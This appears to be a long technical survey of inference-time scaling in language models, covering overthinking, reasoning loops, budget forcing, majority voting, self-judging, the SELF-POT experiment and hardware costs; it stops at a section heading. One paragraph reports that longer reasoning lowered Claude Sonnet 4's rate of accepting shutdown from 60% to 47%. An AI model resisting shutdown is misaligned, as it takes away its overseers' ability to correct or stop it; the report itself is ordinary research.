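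## When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

On factual questions, longer reasoning mostly left accuracy unchanged. On some other tasks it lowers accuracy. Researchers usually call this overthinking, but the word can refer to several problems, which affect a score in different ways:

| Problem | Effect on the score | Would a higher token limit help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps writing after it has the right answer | None, though the answer costs more | No |
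| The model replaces a right answer with a wrong one | Accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer | No, and it may do harm |
| The text repeats in a loop | Usually no answer, which counts as wrong | Rarely |
| The trace reaches the token limit too early | No answer, or a rushed one | Often |

Models of every size waste tokens and abandon correct answers. Small models get stuck in loops more often and also tend to lose more accuracy when a program forces them to keep reasoning.

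Caveman's *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* gives an example of unnecessary reasoning. Inkling-2-Mini, a model with 26 billion parameters that uses 3.4 billion per token, had to write a short program that counts the items liked by enough of a user's friends. It planned the program in a few lines, then miscounted one of the worked examples, recounted it, and drafted the whole program before writing it again as the answer. The reasoning took 778 tokens. A version that Caveman trained to reason more briefly used 48 and also wrote a correct program.

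Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model abandoned an answer, got stuck in a loop or was cut off before it finished, because all three count as wrong. The token limit therefore matters a lot when comparing reasoning models. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, found that limits below 16,000 tokens substantially lowered scores on AIME, while higher limits added little.

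### Declines in large models

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which accuracy might fall as models reason for longer. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The smallest open models had 32 billion parameters, so the results are not direct evidence about small models.

"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, the researchers set the amount of reasoning through the prompt, with a token budget and phrases such as "think harder", or through OpenAI's low, medium or high setting. In the natural setup, the prompt did not mention a budget, and the researchers drew five answers to each question and sorted them by length. The natural setup avoids any side effects of the instructions, but it cannot show that length causes mistakes,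 since a model that has already gone wrong may write more as a result.

One group of tasks hid a trivial question among distractions. A prompt might say that the user has an apple and an orange, add irrelevant statements about probability, and then ask how many fruits there are. The answer was always two. Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew, in both setups. With five distractions, R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest natural answers and 30% for its longest, but it showed no such drop in the controlled setup. o3's accuracy was steadier. When the distractions were pieces of Python code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup, R1's did not change significantly, and o3's improved. In the traces, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions.

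Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Adding 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

The third group was 200 logic puzzles of the kind a user tried on VibeThinker-3B. In the natural setup, the longest answers from Opus 4, o3 and R1 were less accurate than the shortest. The pattern was less clear in the controlled setup, where Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered.

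Gema and colleagues also asked models about being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Most of their other safety questions showed little or no trend.

On GSM8K and other standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. The declines occurred on tasks built to produce them, so they don't show how often longer reasoning lowers accuracy on ordinary questions.

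### Success on longer problems

A problem can also need long reasoning because it has many steps. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, studied this with DeepSeek's distilled models at five sizes, from 1.5B to 70B. The tasks were to add n numbers, check whether n brackets nest properly, tell whether a string of n ones and zeros has an even number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list of n numbers. They tested values of n from 2 to 500, with 100 problems at each value.

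For every model, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with n:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν).

Here p₀ is the chance of success on the smallest problems, p∞ is the chance that remains on very long ones (for example from lucky guesses), and ν sets the length of problem the model can handle. For addition, ν was 26.4 at 1.5B parameters and 363.5 at 70B. It grew as the 0.69th power of model size, so doubling the parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6.

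Simple assumptions about errors give the same curve. Suppose a model adds one number at a time, makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and never corrects it. The chance that all n steps are right is (1 − ε)^n, or about e^(−εn), so ν is about 1/ε. Under these assumptions, the 1.5B model makes a mistake on 3.8% of steps and the 70B model on 0.28%. Real mistakes may not be independent. Laber and colleagues also counted a trace as wrong if it had not finished after 75,000 tokens, so some of the apparent error rate may come from loops and cut-off traces.

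The curve also shows when repeated attempts can make up for size. Ignoring the floor p∞ and taking p₀ as 1, the fitted values of ν give:

| Numbers to add | 1.5B, one attempt | 70B, one attempt | Attempts the 1.5B model needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 97% | 3 |
| 50 | 15% | 87% | 13 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 76% | 62 |
| 200 | 0.05% | 58% | 1,700 |

The last column assumes independent attempts and a perfect way to recognise the right sum. The 70B model is 47 times as large as the 1.5B model, so with traces of equal length, 47 attempts by the small model take about as much compute as one by the large model. The small model uses less compute when adding up to about 90 numbers. Beyond that, the number of attempts it needs grows so fast that the large model uses less.

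Voting is also a weak substitute for written steps on such problems. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Gemma 3 12B worked through a long series of small calculations. A majority vote over short answers at each turn helped slightly, but a reasoning trace with the same number of tokens helped much more.

Laber and colleagues found that correct answers got longer as problems grew, but their length did not differ consistently between model sizes. On the list task, doubling the list made correct answers 1.43 to 1.48 times as long for every model. Similar lengths favour small models, because they use less compute per token. However, the averages include only correct answers, so they omit the tokens a small model uses on its many failures. When Zeng and colleagues averaged over all answers, the 1.5B model used the most tokens on average of any model they tested.

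The study covers one family of models from early 2025, and newer small models may make far fewer mistakes per step. But if their accuracy still declined exponentially, they would be at a growing disadvantage on longer problems unless their error rate were as low as the large model's.

### Forcing a model to keep reasoning

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) introduced budget forcing, a simple way to control how long a model reasons. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 reasoning traces from a Gemini model, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. When the model tried to end its reasoning, a program blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait", so the model kept reasoning. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then reread the word after "Wait" and found the third. To shorten reasoning, the program inserted the end marker itself.

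Budget forcing raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems solved to 17. The gain levelled off after about six uses of "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into a loop.

Later experiments with smaller models found that accuracy then falls. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B, 7B and 8B models. These are the results for the 1.5B model on GSM8K, where "parallel" means a majority vote over separate traces:

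| Method | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reasoning | 385 | 82.2% |
| "Wait" | 1,100 | 87.3% |
| "Wait" | 15,980 | 70.3% |
| Parallel | about 16,000 | 92.3% |

The larger models in Gema and colleagues' experiment showed no such drop in accuracy on GSM8K. Size may explain part of the difference, but the method may too, since those models could stop reasoning on their own.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gain is an illusion. They sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and found that the answers varied more as the trace grew. More varied answers include the right one more often at first, but eventually too many of them are wrong. This may explain why accuracy rises and then falls, but a user who gets one answer still benefits from the early five-point gain, whatever its cause.

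Zeng and colleagues made several models continue reasoning for 40 extra rounds on AIME problems. The 1.5B model's accuracy fell steadily, partly because it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. DeepSeek's 14B and 32B distilled models improved at first and then fluctuated. But QwQ, another 32B model, declined like the 1.5B one, so size alone does not prevent the decline. They also found that wrong answers to a question were longer on average than right ones at every model size, with a wider gap for weaker models. This does not prove that length causes the errors, because a model may write more when it is stuck.

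At a fixed budget, these results favour generating several separate traces over forcing one trace to run longer. *Scaling over Scaling* (2025) similarly reports that a 1.5B model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024 with 32 parallel answers and 30.0% with sequential reasoning on the same budget. Separate traces also need less compute for attention.

*L1* (2025), which trains models to control the length of their reasoning, reports the opposite, with majority voting almost always worse than longer reasoning for the same number of tokens. Training probably explains the difference. A model can learn to use a longer trace, whereas appending "Wait" makes it continue past the point where it learned to stop. VibeThinker-3B also learned to write long traces, so the failures of budget forcing are not evidence against its approach.

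### Loops

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models repeat themselves on AIME problems. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token.

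| Model | Answers that loop at low temperature |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |

Every reasoning model tested looped at low temperature, and within a family the smaller models looped more. Looping was also more common on harder problems. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at hard problems and 13% of attempts at easy ones. Looping became much less common as the temperature rose towards 1.0, which is why developers usually recommend a fairly high setting.

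Pipis and colleagues trace many loops to things the small student model failed to learn from its teacher. Suppose that at one point the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the student cannot tell the right step from four other plausible ones, it spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is now the most likely choice. At temperature zero the student always picks the most likely choice, so it keeps restating the fact.

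A higher temperature lets the student try the other steps, but the right one still has a probability of only 14%, so the trace takes longer than it should. In the experiments, the small OpenThinker models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher at high temperatures. A model can also loop by repeating a mistake. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made the same error, reached the same contradiction and started again several times. Once text has begun to repeat, the model also assigns a higher probability to repeating it again.

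Training can remove most loops even from very small models. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, 15.74% of a 1.2B model's answers looped after an intermediate stage of training, and 14.98% did after fine-tuning on examples. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, with any looping answer treated as the worse one, lowered the share to 4.32%. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for repetition then lowered it to 0.36%.

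Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a narrower correction, which finds the token that starts a loop and trains the model to prefer sensible alternatives at that position. On hard mathematics and programming prompts, this cut the loop rate in an early version of a 2.6B model from 10.2% to 1.4%, and Liquid AI reports that the model's test scores rose as a result. These percentages are not directly comparable with the AIME figures, which come from different prompts and settings.

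### Stopping earlier and writing less

The simplest remedy for overthinking is to stop the model early. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing to make two 32B models reason for set lengths on 60 AIME problems. The DeepSeek model scored 53.8% with 8,000 tokens, 55.8% with 12,000 and 54.9% with 16,000. Stopping at 8,000 tokens instead of 16,000 would halve the budget and lower accuracy by about one point. On MATH-500, the best length ranged from 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest, so any single limit would be too long for some problems or too short for others.

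These figures warrant caution because the decline after 12,000 tokens amounts to about half of one problem out of 60. The paper also describes one deterministic answer per problem, which could give a score of 55.0% or 56.7%, but not 55.8%.

A strict token limit can also waste the reasoning it interrupts. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes inserting a sentence that marks the reasoning as finished, so that the model goes straight to writing its solution. For the same number of tokens, this gave better accuracy than cutting off a normal reasoning trace at the limit.

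Developers can instead train a model to write less, as Weibo's team did with VibeThinker-3B. Caveman reports that, at a high effort setting, its version of Inkling-2-Mini used 43.1% fewer reasoning tokens across nine benchmarks, with accuracy at 100.5% of the original's. At low effort, where there was presumably less to trim, it used 26.4% fewer tokens, with accuracy at 95.6% of the original's. Caveman took these measurements itself and ran most of the benchmarks only once.

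The choice of training examples also matters. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning*, collected short, medium and long correct solutions to about 1,300 problems and trained an 8B and a 32B model to write at each length on request. Both models did worse at the longest setting on GSM8K and MATH-500, though harder problems benefited from medium or long reasoning. Although the long training solutions all reached the right answer, they contained more wrong steps, which the models may have learned to make.

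The researchers then had the 32B model solve new problems at all three lengths and trained the original model on the shortest correct solution to each. The resulting model outperformed other 32B models trained on a teacher's traces. This method needs problems with known answers.

A user without the answer key can still use length when voting. Zeng and colleagues divide the number of votes for each answer by the logarithm of the average length of the traces behind it, and pick the answer with the highest result. With 16 traces per problem, this raised the 1.5B model's AIME score from 40.0% to 42.2% and the 32B DeepSeek model's from 72.9% to 73.8%, but slightly lowered the scores of the 14B model and QwQ. The changes are small because the logarithm gives length little weight. If six traces averaging 10,000 tokens support one answer, five traces for another win only if they average fewer than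 about 2,150 tokens.

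## Tasks with no automatic check: the SELF-POT experiment

Extra inference helps only if a correct answer reaches the user. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof, but most other work has no such check. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published SELF-POT, which tested five low-cost models on 350 tasks with up to four times the budget of a single answer. The cost included every call to a model, even those to choose or criticise answers. On average, extra inference raised scores in mathematics and lowered them in app workflows. In programming, the result depended on how the system chose an answer. No low-cost model used extra inference to match a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5 for less money. One did match Opus for less in programming, but with a single answer.

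### Tasks, models and budgets

Yang and colleagues fixed the tasks before any test run, so they could not favour tasks on which extra inference happened to work:

- **Mathematics:** 60 competition problems, with no feedback while the model works.
- **Programming:** 100 problems from the contest site AtCoder. The model can run its program on the example inputs published with each problem.
- **App workflows:** 160 tasks from AppWorld, in which the model operates simulated apps.
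- **Terminal work:** 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which the model carries out by typing commands to a computer.

A hidden grader scores the result in all four domains, but the models cannot consult it.

The low-cost models are GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Several of them are not small. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next need as much memory as large models even though they use only a few billion parameters per token. The experiment therefore compares cheap models with an expensive one, and gives only indirect evidence about models under 10 billion parameters.

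A single answer in mathematics or programming could run to 131,072 tokens, and a single run of a workflow or terminal task to 393,216. The other methods had multiples of these limits:

| Token limit | Mathematics and programming | Workflows and terminal work |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | One answer | One run |
| 2× | Two answers; a vote or the public examples decide | Two plans; the model picks one and carries it out |
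| 4×, parallel | Three answers; the same model reads them and picks one | Four plans; the model picks one and carries it out |
| 4×, revision | One answer; the model criticises it and may rewrite it | One run; the model reviews its progress after every two steps |

Only Flash and Qwen3-Next used revision, because the other models could not fit both an answer and a full-length critique in their context. Each model attempted each task once with each method, so a difference of one or two tasks may be due to chance.

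### Finding a correct answer and submitting it

When a system chooses among finished answers, its accuracy is

accuracy = coverage × conversion.

Conversion is the share of covered tasks, those with at least one correct candidate, on which the system submits a correct one. GLM-5 wrote three programs for each of the 100 programming problems and had a correct one for 88. Acting as its own judge, it submitted a correct program for 55, so its conversion was 55/88 = 0.625 and its accuracy was 0.88 × 0.625 = 0.55. With a single attempt, it had solved 66. The extra attempts produced correct programs for 22 more problems, but after judging, the model solved 11 fewer than it had with one attempt.

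Most of this loss was not bad judgement. On 27 of the 33 problems that GLM-5 lost, the judging stage returned no usable choice, which counted as a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues then applied other rules to the saved programs without generating new ones. These are the totals for all five models, which solved 419 of the 500 problems with a single attempt:

| How the system chose among three programs | Correct submissions out of 500 |
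|---|---|
| Model judge | 376 |
| Model judge, or the first non-empty program if the judge returned none | 437 |
| Public examples | 453 |
| Perfect choice | 457 |

With a simple fallback, the judge thus went from 8.6 points below a single attempt to 3.6 points above it. Selecting by the public examples did better still, and only partly because it always returned a program. In the 98 cases where the three programs included both correct and incorrect ones, this method chose a correct program 94 times, compared with 78 for the judge with the fallback. Dropping the judge also cut the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model.

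Public examples, like weak software tests, can let wrong programs pass, but here they led to the wrong choice on only four of the 457 problems where a correct program was available. The researchers also tried using the judge only to break ties on the examples. Programs tied in 465 of 498 cases, but in 426 of those every tied program was correct, so the judge's choice rarely mattered. This method solved 452 problems.

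Math problems come with no examples to test an answer against. Generating three answers and having a judge choose one raised the average math score by 4.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 7.7. Flash went from 46 to 52 correct out of 60. Qwen3-Next produced at least one correct answer for 38 problems, but the judge chose a wrong answer for eight of them, leaving 30 correct, one fewer than with a single attempt.

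A majority vote over the same three answers would have produced most of the gain. Across the five models, a single attempt gave 173 correct answers, the vote 182 and the judge 185, or 186 with the fallback. The difference between the vote and the judge could easily be due to chance, and the vote cost 12% to 21% less.

### When revision helps

Revision can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones. Suppose that a share p of the first answers is right, and that revision repairs a share r of the wrong answers and loses a share d of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

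Δ = (1 − p)r − pd.

This is positive only when p is below r/(r + d), because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more correct ones to spoil.

In mathematics, Flash and Qwen3-Next together had 77 right first answers out of 120, so p was 0.64. Revision corrected 2 of the 43 wrong answers (r = 0.047) and made 1 of the 77 right answers wrong (d = 0.013). The threshold r/(r + d) was 0.78, above p, so revision helped, though only by 0.8 points. In programming, 175 of 200 first answers were right. Revision corrected none of the wrong answers and made one right answer wrong, so the threshold was zero and accuracy fell by half a point.

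The models changed even less than these small numbers suggest. One of the two recovered mathematics answers was wrong the first time only because the model ran out of tokens. The lost program was correct, but the critique used up the remaining tokens and the software discarded it. In 320 attempts at revision, the models repaired one finished wrong answer and spoiled one right answer.

A model that revises more freely can make more answers worse. The revision model that Snell and colleagues trained turned 38% of correct answers into wrong ones. At that rate, a model that is right half the time would have to fix more than 38% of its wrong answers for a revision to improve its accuracy.

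### Actions that cannot be taken back

A model can answer a mathematics problem three times without changing the problem. In an app workflow, the model is an agent that takes actions through tools, so one attempt can affect the next. For example, it might send a payment to the wrong person, and the next attempt would begin with the money gone.

The usual formula for coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^k, assumes that every attempt starts from the same state. Suppose an attempt succeeds 50% of the time, fails harmlessly 30% of the time and does lasting damage 20% of the time. An agent that tries again after each harmless failure has at most a 71% chance of success, or 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), however many attempts it makes. With a fresh start each time, its chance would approach 100% as the number of attempts grew.

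Yang and colleagues therefore did not let agents reset a task or choose among finished runs. The agents could compare plans but carried out only one. Nobody knows how the rejected plans would have turned out, so these tasks have no coverage figure.

On workflows, choosing between two plans lowered the average score by 4.2 points, and choosing among four lowered it by 4.6. Much of this loss came from two models that often failed before taking any action. With two plans, the planning or selection stage failed on 117 of 160 tasks for gpt-oss-120b and on 159 for MiniMax. These models often left out the final plan or wrote tool commands where the software expected a plan. Without them, the average losses shrink to about 0.8 and 1.3 points. Flash improved slightly, from 78 completed workflows to 82 with two plans and 81 with four. The experiment shows that the planning stages were unreliable, but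 it provides little evidence about the value of comparing plans when those stages work.

The evidence against self-review is stronger. Flash completed 78 workflows without it and 55 with it. With self-review, Flash completed 11 workflows it had otherwise failed, but failed 34 it had otherwise completed. This difference remained statistically significant after correction for the study's 44 comparisons. Qwen3-Next completed none either way, so the average loss for the two models was 7.2 points. On terminal tasks, Flash solved 3 of 30 with a single run and none with self-review. The other four low-cost models solved none with any method tested on them.

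Small agents can benefit from their speed when time is short. In *Timely Machine* (2026), an 8B model beat 14B and 32B models at the game Detective when all had the same time limit, between 50 and 120 seconds, and the game responded instantly. When responses are slow, models of different sizes complete a similar number of steps, and the larger ones use them better. Models from 0.6B to 4B did worse than the larger ones however fast the tools were.

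### Accuracy and cost compared with Opus

The table sets Opus 5.5's single attempt against the most accurate low-cost result in each domain. Flash produced all four, and two of them used no extra inference:

| Domain | Opus 5.5 | Cost per task | Best low-cost result | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57 of 60 | $0.103 | 52, with three answers and a judge | $0.176 |
| Programming | 93 of 100 | $0.028 | 99, with one answer | $0.013 |
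| App workflows | 148 of 160 | $0.097 | 82, with two plans | $0.020 |
| Terminal work | 13 of 30 | $1.930 | 3, with one run | $0.307 |

Opus's programming score of 93 is too low because six of its seven failed programs used numpy, a common library that the grading system lacked. With numpy installed, Opus scores 99, the same as Flash, which costs about half as much. The correction also removes an apparent success for extra inference. Two attempts raised gpt-oss-120b from 91 to 97, which is above Opus's original score but below its corrected one, and at almost twice the cost.

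In mathematics, Flash with three answers and a judge costs more than Opus at DeepSeek's peak price and solves five fewer problems. Outside peak hours, DeepSeek charges about half as much, which lowers the cost to $0.088 per task. Using a vote instead of a judge lowers it further to $0.072 and solves 50 problems. Both versions are then cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

Low costs on workflows can be misleading because an agent that fails early spends very little. When MiniMax had to write two plans, its cost fell from $0.094 to $0.001 per task, and it completed one workflow. Flash's low cost is more meaningful because it spent about $0.04 for each workflow it completed, compared with about $0.10 for Opus. But Flash left almost half the workflows undone or wrong, and a user without the hidden grader would have to find out which ones.

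### How a vote settles on a wrong answer

Voting was nearly as good as judging on mathematics in SELF-POT, but taking more votes doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. If it answers ten times, there is a 97% chance that at least one answer is right. But as the number of votes grows, each answer's share approaches its probability, so the 40% answer becomes almost certain to win.

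Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the accuracy of voting on a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. They measured this limit with saved answers from Hugging Face's experiment, in which Llama 3.2 1B answered each MATH-500 problem 256 times. At least one answer was right on 88% of problems, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 answers, compared with 27% for a single answer. The right answer made up more than half of the answers on only 20% of problems, so it often won the vote without a majority.

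On hard questions, voting can hurt more often than it helps. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because a question that the model gets right 20% of the time can lose at most 20 points, while one it gets right 40% of the time can gain up to 60.

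Agreement among the answers was a poor guide to which questions to vote on. Where Qwen's answers agreed most, the vote was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than on the questions where its answers agreed least. Long reasoning may make agreement even less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and found that two wrong answers were more likely to be identical when it was on. Even so, none of the confidence-weighted alternatives Althoubi tested was reliably better than a plain vote.

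A better way of choosing among sampled answers would correct only some of the majority vote's errors. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition problems to three reasoning models with 8, 20 and 30 billion parameters. A majority vote over 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect way of choosing could not have corrected the rest.

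Ma and Zhang then tried replacing the voted answer when at least six of eight new attempts agreed on a different one. Having the same model reason through the problem again changed almost nothing. Having it write programs to calculate the answer added 2.6 points without replacing any right answers with wrong ones. A stronger model could also correct the 8B model's votes, but a vote over the stronger model's eight answers alone was more accurate than the combination, so anyone who can run the stronger model has little reason to start with the weaker one.

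### Small models as judges

The judges in SELF-POT were fairly large models. Smaller ones have mostly done poorly. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested ten models trained as judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and following instructions. Each judge chose among ten answers, one of them the generator's default answer without random sampling. The researchers scored the choice as

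h = (judge − default) / (perfect choice − default),

so a judge that adds nothing scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The 7B and 8B judges scored between −0.15 and 0.04, and the 70B judges between 0.10 and 0.18. If the default answers are right 60% of the time and a perfect choice would reach 80%, the best of the small judges brings accuracy to 60.8% and the best large one to 63.5%.

The judges helped most with following instructions and less with mathematics, where none reliably beat a majority vote. In programming, they mostly made results worse. Some judges also wrote critiques that the generator used to revise its answer, but revision never beat both of the simpler options, which were keeping the default answer and choosing among ten. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 of these revisions and found cases where judges praised wrong answers for being easy to follow and criticized correct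 ones for their style.

Those judges were built on models from 2024 or earlier, but newer small models also struggle to judge their own answers. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (November 2026), Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b write 128 answers per problem and score them. For a pair of one right and one wrong answer, let q be the chance that the model scores the wrong one at least as high. The researchers split this error into two parts:

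q = q² + q(1 − q).

The second part, the variance, comes from inconsistent scoring. Averaging repeated scores makes the ranking more consistent, so q moves towards 0 or 1 and the variance disappears. But if the model usually prefers the wrong answer, q moves towards 1, and the first part, the bias, grows to make up the whole error. Voting fails in the same way when the most common answer is wrong. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with enough compute, bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error.

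The researchers' own method, SCORPIO, has the model score answers in random groups of four, because it judges better when it can compare them. SCORPIO beat earlier methods by 2 to 7 points in mathematics and puzzles but did less well in programming. Its accuracy was still 14.3 points below coverage on average. Adding more judges does not always help and, according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), can make a system more likely to accept a wrong answer if the judges share blind spots.

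*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models as small as 1.5B parameters judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task, and solved problems with fewer tokens. Without such training, the value of self-checking depends on the questions. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking helped Phi-2 and several Qwen models recognise their right answers on school science questions, but was much less reliable on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

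A stronger model can also judge a small model's answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found cases in which Gemma 2 models with 2 or 9 billion parameters matched the 27B version with fewer FLOP when Qwen3-32B or GPT-4o checked the answers. But Qwen3-32B is larger than all three Gemma models, so the user still needs access to a large model.

### Planning, writing and research

All the tasks so far have a right answer or a final state that someone can grade, as do those in one of the broadest studies of extra inference, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested nine large models on eight kinds of problem, including scheduling meetings, navigating mazes and finding the shortest route through a set of points. With up to 256 attempts and a perfect checker, GPT-4o's score on small route problems rose from 42% to 95%, close to that of OpenAI's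 o1, but it barely improved on large ones.

Balachandran and colleagues did not test social or common-sense reasoning. They note that some people credit extra inference with improvements in these areas too, but that training on human feedback could be the cause. To tell the two apart, researchers would need versions of the same model from before and after each kind of training.

Open-ended writing poses a different problem, because a model's answers to a prompt may all be about equally good. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, adapted voting to free text. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar answers, and returns the most central member of the largest group. They tested this on three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, with up to 64 answers per prompt. On mathematics, voting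 added 10 to 29 points of accuracy. On prompts such as brainstorming and creative writing, it added at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale.

The reason was that almost all the answers to an open-ended prompt meant the same thing. A 7B model's answers were just as uniform, so size did not explain this. The 3B model's answers varied much more before its developers trained it to follow instructions, so that training is the likely cause. Raising the temperature to get more varied answers lowered the quality score by 0.64 points. GPT-4o mini scored the answers' quality, and its ranking of 100 answers agreed fairly well with that of two of the researchers.

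A vote also favours the most typical answer, which may not be the best. A scorer trained on people's preferences can select for quality instead. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes an 8B scorer for fiction that chose among 16 stories by Llama 3.1 70B. Its choice was worse than another scorer's in less than 30% of comparisons. This shows that a small model can usefully judge writing, but a 70B model wrote the stories.

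Research plans are harder to judge because their flaws may not show until someone carries them out. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether models could recognise methodologically sound proposals for machine-learning research. Every model was 4 to 19 points less accurate when rating one proposal alone than when comparing two. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate at rating single proposals, at 68.8%. More inference made each model more accurate, with diminishing returns, but did not seem to make up for using a weaker model.

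## What heavy inference costs in hardware, time and energy

By the 2N rule, a 32B model uses over fifty times as much compute per token as a 0.6B model. When both write long reasoning traces on a busy data-centre chip, the larger one can need less than three times as much chip time, because the chip spends most of its time reading memory. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included memory reads in its estimates of chip time and compared Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. Below about 14B, moving to a larger model raised accuracy with less chip time than giving the small one longer traces or more attempts.

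### The cost of rereading the cache

To write a token, a chip needs the model's weights and the KV cache. For every earlier token, each layer of the model stores keys, which it uses to judge how relevant that token is, and values, which hold the information it takes from the token. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, and each stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, that makes

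2 × 28 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 114,688 bytes per token,

or about 3.5 GB for a 32,000-token trace. The model's weights take up only 1.2 GB.

When a chip generates several traces together, it reads the model's weights once per step for all of them, as in the retry experiment by Galanti and colleagues. But each trace has its own cache, and the chip rereads all of it for every new token. Over a trace of L tokens, the chip reads about L²/2 cache entries, so doubling the trace's length roughly quadruples the cache reads.

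For one trace with a short prompt, the cost model is

cost = 2PL + rDL² + I × DL².

- 2PL is the arithmetic with the model's P parameters, as in the 2N rule.
- rDL² is the arithmetic of attention. D is how many numbers the cache holds per token, and r is how many of the model's attention heads use each one.
- I × DL² is the cost of reading the cache. The chip reads DL² bytes in total, and I is the number of FLOP it could have done in the time it takes to read one byte.

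Sadhukhan and colleagues leave out the reading of the weights, because a large batch of texts shares it. For Nvidia's B200, I is about 290 at 16-bit precision. A trace of 32,768 tokens then costs, in FLOP or their equivalent:

| Term | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with parameters | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Arithmetic of attention | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Reading the cache | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4.1 × 10¹⁶ |
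| Total | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ |

The 32B model has 53 times as many parameters as the 0.6B model, but its trace takes only 2.4 times the resources to generate. Its cache is about 2.3 times as large, at 8 GB against 3.5 GB. Across the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters enlarges the cache by only about 18%.

This leaves a small model little room to make up for its size by writing more. A 14B model that writes 8,000 tokens does as much arithmetic with its parameters as a 4B model that writes 28,000. Under the new cost model, the 4B model can write only about 9,000 tokens on the 14B model's budget.

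### The 14B threshold

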